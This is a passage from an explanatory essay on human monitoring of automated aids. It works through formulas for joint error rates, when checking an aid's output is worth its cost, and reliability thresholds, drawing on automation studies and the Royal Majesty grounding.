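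Bagheri and Jamieson compared this schedule with eye movements from their own 24-participant repeat of the 1993 experiment. People whose automation stayed at the high reliability level looked at the gauges less than the other groups, and significantly less efficiently than the optimum. The groups with alternating reliability did not differ significantly from the optimum on the gauges. By Moray's standard, the first group seems to have been complacent.

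Bagheri and Jamieson drew the opposite conclusion because of how the behaviour changed. The group's monitoring got worse over the first three ten-minute blocks, then improved, and by the eighth block it was comparable to that of the other groups. They argued that complacency should grow with long use of a reliable system, whereas this group's poor monitoring eventually went away. That is a good argument against the claim about experience, but it doesn't show that these people were looking often enough in the first half hour. The group also kept catching fewer failures even after it looked at the gauges about as efficiently as everyone else, so the improved monitoring evidently didn't help it notice more of them.

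The finding that reliability makes no difference to the optimal schedule depends on how Bagheri and Jamieson scored missed failures. They used the percentage missed, so missing both failures in a block with the better automation counted as much as missing all seven in a block with the worse one. If each missed failure counted equally, the gauges would matter less when the automation was better, and the best schedule would include fewer looks at them. The difference might be small, because the three tasks hardly competed, and a person following the optimal schedule could do nearly perfectly on all of them.

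A person who checks the gauges every 4.3 seconds looks at them about 140 times in ten minutes. That is 20 looks for each failure with the less reliable automation and 70 with the more reliable automation, where nearly every look shows nothing wrong. Bagheri and Jamieson suggested that people look less partly because they so rarely find a problem. They also questioned why anyone would automate the task if users still had to check this often, since the same schedule would let a person catch almost all the faults by hand.

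### Counting all the errors

A user who looks less may miss more of the system's failures and still make fewer mistakes overall. Let *a* be the aid's reliability, *d* the share of its wrong outputs that the user catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the user wrongly overrides. If the user puts right every wrong output they catch, the joint error rate is

*E* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) + *af*.

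The first part covers errors that the aid makes and the user misses. The second covers errors that the user introduces.

Suppose first that the user never overrides a correct output, so *f* is 0. If an aid is 90 per cent reliable and its user catches 80 per cent of its errors, 0.10 × 0.20, or 2.0 per cent, of cases end up wrong. If an aid is 99 per cent reliable and its user catches only 30 per cent of its errors, 0.01 × 0.70, or 0.7 per cent, end up wrong. These invented numbers show that joint performance can improve greatly even when the user catches a much smaller share of the aid's errors. If the second user's catch rate stays at 30 per cent, the second pair does worse than the first only when its aid is less than about 97.1 per cent reliable.

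Overriding correct outputs changes the totals considerably.

| Aid's reliability | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 80% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 30% | 0% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 30% | 2% | 2.7% |

In the last row, someone who accepted every output without a glance would be wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, so the user's scrutiny has nearly tripled the errors. In general, overriding an aid beats accepting everything only when

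*f* / *d* < (1 − *a*) / *a*.

To do better than a 90 per cent reliable aid alone, a user has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one. With a 99 per cent reliable aid, the user has to be more than 99 times as likely. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was 75 per cent accurate, so people needed a ratio above three. Their ratio was about 1.4, which is why they did worse than the AI alone.

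Needless overriding is common in simpler tasks too. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that also stated how certain it was. The aid was very good at separating signals from noise (its sensitivity, *d*′, was 3, or about 93 per cent correct if signals and noise are equally common and it favours neither answer). People working with it performed poorly, close to the least efficient modelled ways of combining two opinions, and they used the aid's judgements less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) similarly summarises earlier work as showing that highly reliable automation raises performance above what people achieve alone, but not as far as complete dependence on it would.

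An experiment that records only missed failures can't show this problem, because it measures *d* but not *f*. A person who rejected everything would score perfectly on failure detection.

### When a check is worth its cost

The joint error rate gives every mistake the same weight and treats checking as free. To decide whether to check a particular output, the user has to compare the cost of the check, *c*, with the loss it can be expected to prevent. If *L* is the loss from an uncaught error, a check is worth making when

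(1 − *a*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Here *d* is the chance that the check exposes an error if there is one. The cost includes whatever the user neglects while checking and any time spent on outputs that turn out to be right.

Suppose a check costs $2 of somebody's time and exposes 80 per cent of errors. With a 99 per cent reliable aid, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.8 per cent of what an error would cost. If an error would cost $100, that is 80 cents, less than the cost of the check, so the user should accept the output. Skipping the check would be over-reliance on the same aid if an error would cost $50,000, because the expected loss prevented is then $400.

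| Aid's reliability | Loss above which a $2 check is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 90% | $25 |
| 99% | $250 |
| 99.9% | $2,500 |
| 99.99% | $25,000 |

Higher reliability justifies less checking, but high stakes can cancel the effect. The officers of the Royal Majesty could have been right that GPS was excellent and still wrong not to check it, because the grounding cost about $7 million. Suppose that one hourly position in 10,000 was wrong in a way that would put the ship aground if nobody noticed. An hourly check that exposed 80 per cent of such errors would have been worth $560 each time. At one in a million, it would have been worth $5.60, roughly the cost of a minute or two of an officer's time with the Loran-C receiver.

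The hourly plots the officers did make used the GPS receiver's own coordinates, so *d* was close to zero and the plots were almost useless as a check on the GPS, however high the stakes. A company that requires more checks without considering what they could reveal may get many that are just as uninformative.

How often to check also depends on how long an error takes to become dangerous. The ship drifted about 17 miles in 34 hours, or half a mile an hour. If the drift was steady, properly comparing the ship's position with an independent one every four hours would have revealed the error before it grew much beyond two miles. In the 1993 experiments, participants had ten seconds to catch a gauge failure. A rule that treats each output separately undervalues checks for persistent failures, because catching one also prevents the errors that would have followed.

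High stakes can also reverse the comparison between the two aids. The more reliable aid left 0.7 per cent of cases wrong and the less reliable one 2.0 per cent, so the more reliable aid is worse if each of its uncaught errors costs more than about 2.9 times as much as each of the other's. If the less reliable aid's errors cost $1,000 each and the more reliable aid's cost $10,000, the expected losses are $20 and $70 per case. This could happen if the more reliable aid handled ordinary cases correctly and failed only in unusual ones, where a person who has done little for months must suddenly take over.

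The rule also doesn't specify whose losses should count. The person who makes the check usually spends the time and effort, while passengers, customers or an employer may bear most of the loss if an error is missed. An officer could therefore check as often as suits him and still check less than the passengers would want. The economist Wiederholt (2011) studied a related problem by modelling people who must plan for different situations but can process only limited information. In the model, people end up unprepared for a situation if it is unlikely, if the right response is unrelated to what they normally do, or if each person gains by acting as the others do. Wiederholt also worked out when society would be better off if people thought harder about rare events.

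### What a clean record proves

To use the rule, people need to know how reliable the aid is, and most of them have only its record to go on. If the failure rate is *q* and failures are independent, the chance of *n* correct outputs in a row is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians find the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate by setting this chance to 5 per cent, which gives

*q* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

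For long runs, this is close to 3/*n*.

| Correct outputs in a row, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Twenty successes in a row cannot rule out that an aid fails in one case out of eight, yet students' trust in the life-support aid rose during such a run. With the figures used above, a cautious user should still make a $2 check after 20 successes whenever an error would cost more than about $18. After 1,000 successes, that threshold would rise to about $840.

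Even a perfect record would not have shown that the Royal Majesty's GPS was reliable enough to leave unchecked. Three and a half years contain about 30,700 hours, and a correct position in every one of them would put the upper bound on the failure rate at roughly one in 10,000. At that rate, an hourly check was worth $560. The evidence was also weaker than the number of hours suggests, because a fault can last for days and hourly positions are therefore not independent.

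People make the same inference outside automation, from even less evidence. Aerossurance describes a near miss on the railway at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in May 2015. A track team had walked back from its work site without incident while trains were running, and assumed it could do the same after lunch, although one safe walk is possible at almost any level of danger.

The calculation holds only if conditions stay the same and the user knows that every output was correct. Thousands of correct positions from a receiver with an intact antenna cable don't show how it will perform if the cable disconnects. Replacing the model behind a chatbot resets the count of correct outputs, at least partly. Unnoticed errors inflate that count because the user treats them as correct.

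Users can also draw on evidence beyond their own record, however. A new officer can reasonably trust GPS on the first day because thousands of other ships have used it, and a manufacturer may have tested an aid on far more cases than any one customer will see. The upper bound of one failure in eight reflects only the user's own experience, so someone with good evidence of this kind would be foolish to treat the aid as if it might fail that often.

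### When an aid stops helping

An aid can be so unreliable that people would do better without it. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated where this happens in a 2007 review, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, by pooling data from 20 studies and comparing people's performance with and without aids of different reliability. Aids stopped helping at a reliability of about 70 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

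Later writers often quote the 70 per cent figure without its margin, which is wide enough to include aids that are right little more than half the time and aids that are right five times out of six. Wickens and Colcombe, citing this work among other studies, put the threshold at around 75 per cent.

No single number could fit every task, because an aid has to improve on what its user could do alone. If an unaided person is wrong in a share *u* of cases, the joint error formula (with *f* at 0) shows that the aid helps only when

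*a* > 1 − *u* / (1 − *d*).

Suppose users catch a third of the aid's errors. If they would be wrong 20 per cent of the time without the aid, it has to be more than 70 per cent reliable to help. That threshold rises to 85 per cent for users who would be wrong 10 per cent of the time, and falls to 55 per cent for those who would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. One might therefore expect a threshold of 70 per cent when averaging over moderately difficult tasks, but it would be far too low for an expert doing an easy one.

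In principle, any aid whose outputs carry some information could help a user who gave them the right weight. Poor aids do harm because people follow them too much or spend too long dealing with them. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep relying on an aid whose reliability is below the threshold even when they would do better to ignore it, which is over-reliance by any standard. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability affected performance more when people had a heavy workload, probably because busy people rely on an aid to protect their performance on other tasks.

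The kind of error matters as well as the number. In Wickens and Colcombe's two experiments, student pilots kept a cursor on target while a traffic display warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. The basic two-state alert was right for 60 of every 80 aircraft in both experiments, a reliability of 75 per cent. The 20 errors were ten missed conflicts and ten false alarms in the first experiment, and four missed conflicts and 16 false alarms in the second.

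Pilots complied less readily with the alerts that were more prone to false alarms, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe had predicted the better tracking, because a pilot who trusts the system to report every conflict doesn't need to check the traffic display when there is no alert. They concluded that designers are justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. The comparison is between two experiments, so other differences between them could have contributed. Too many false alarms may also lead people to ignore alerts altogether.

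More than half of the aircraft in these experiments were on course for a conflict, a far higher rate than real pilots face. If only one case in 100 were a conflict and the rates of misses and false alarms stayed the same, the first alert would be right in about 71 per cent of cases and the second in about 53 per cent, while an alert that never sounded would be right in 99 per cent. About 98 per cent of the second alert's warnings would be false.

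Reliability alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an aid for rare events is worth having. According to an FAA technical note, the measured accuracy of the conflict probe that US air traffic controllers use can be very high or very low depending on how analysts calculate it, so the agency had to settle what to count before it could decide whether the probe was good enough. The drone detector in Chung and Yang's experiment was well below the supposed threshold, but its "Clear" messages could still save people needless checking.

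### Gains on ordinary days and losses at failure

An aid that helps on average can still leave people worse off when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey examined this trade-off in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They compared lower and higher degrees of automation, meaning how much of the job the system takes over. A system with a low degree might only highlight relevant information, while one with a higher degree recommends an action or carries it out.

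People and systems together performed better in routine operation as the degree of automation rose. Workload also tended to fall, though this trend was less clear. When the automation failed, higher degrees of automation led to worse performance and poorer awareness of the situation. These losses were most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing what to do. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that having to make the decision themselves keeps people involved.

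This meta-analysis did not vary reliability, so it does not show that more reliable automation makes failures worse, although writers sometimes cite it as evidence of that. A system that only highlights conflicts can be right 99.9 per cent of the time, while one that resolves them can be right 80 per cent of the time. In practice, the systems that act by themselves are often the more reliable ones, since few companies would let an unreliable system do so. It is therefore easy to blame reliability in the field for an effect of handing over the decision.

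Reliability does determine whether the trade is worth making. If a higher degree of automation gains *G* in each routine case and loses *H* in each failure, it pays when

*a* × *G* > (1 − *a*) × *H*.

A system that saves one minute when it works and adds 30 minutes when it fails breaks even at a reliability of about 96.8 per cent. At 99 per cent, it saves a net total of about 69 minutes in every 100 cases. If each failure added 200 minutes instead, a system with 99 per cent reliability would lose more time than it saved, and the designers might do better to have it analyse the situation and leave the decision to a person.
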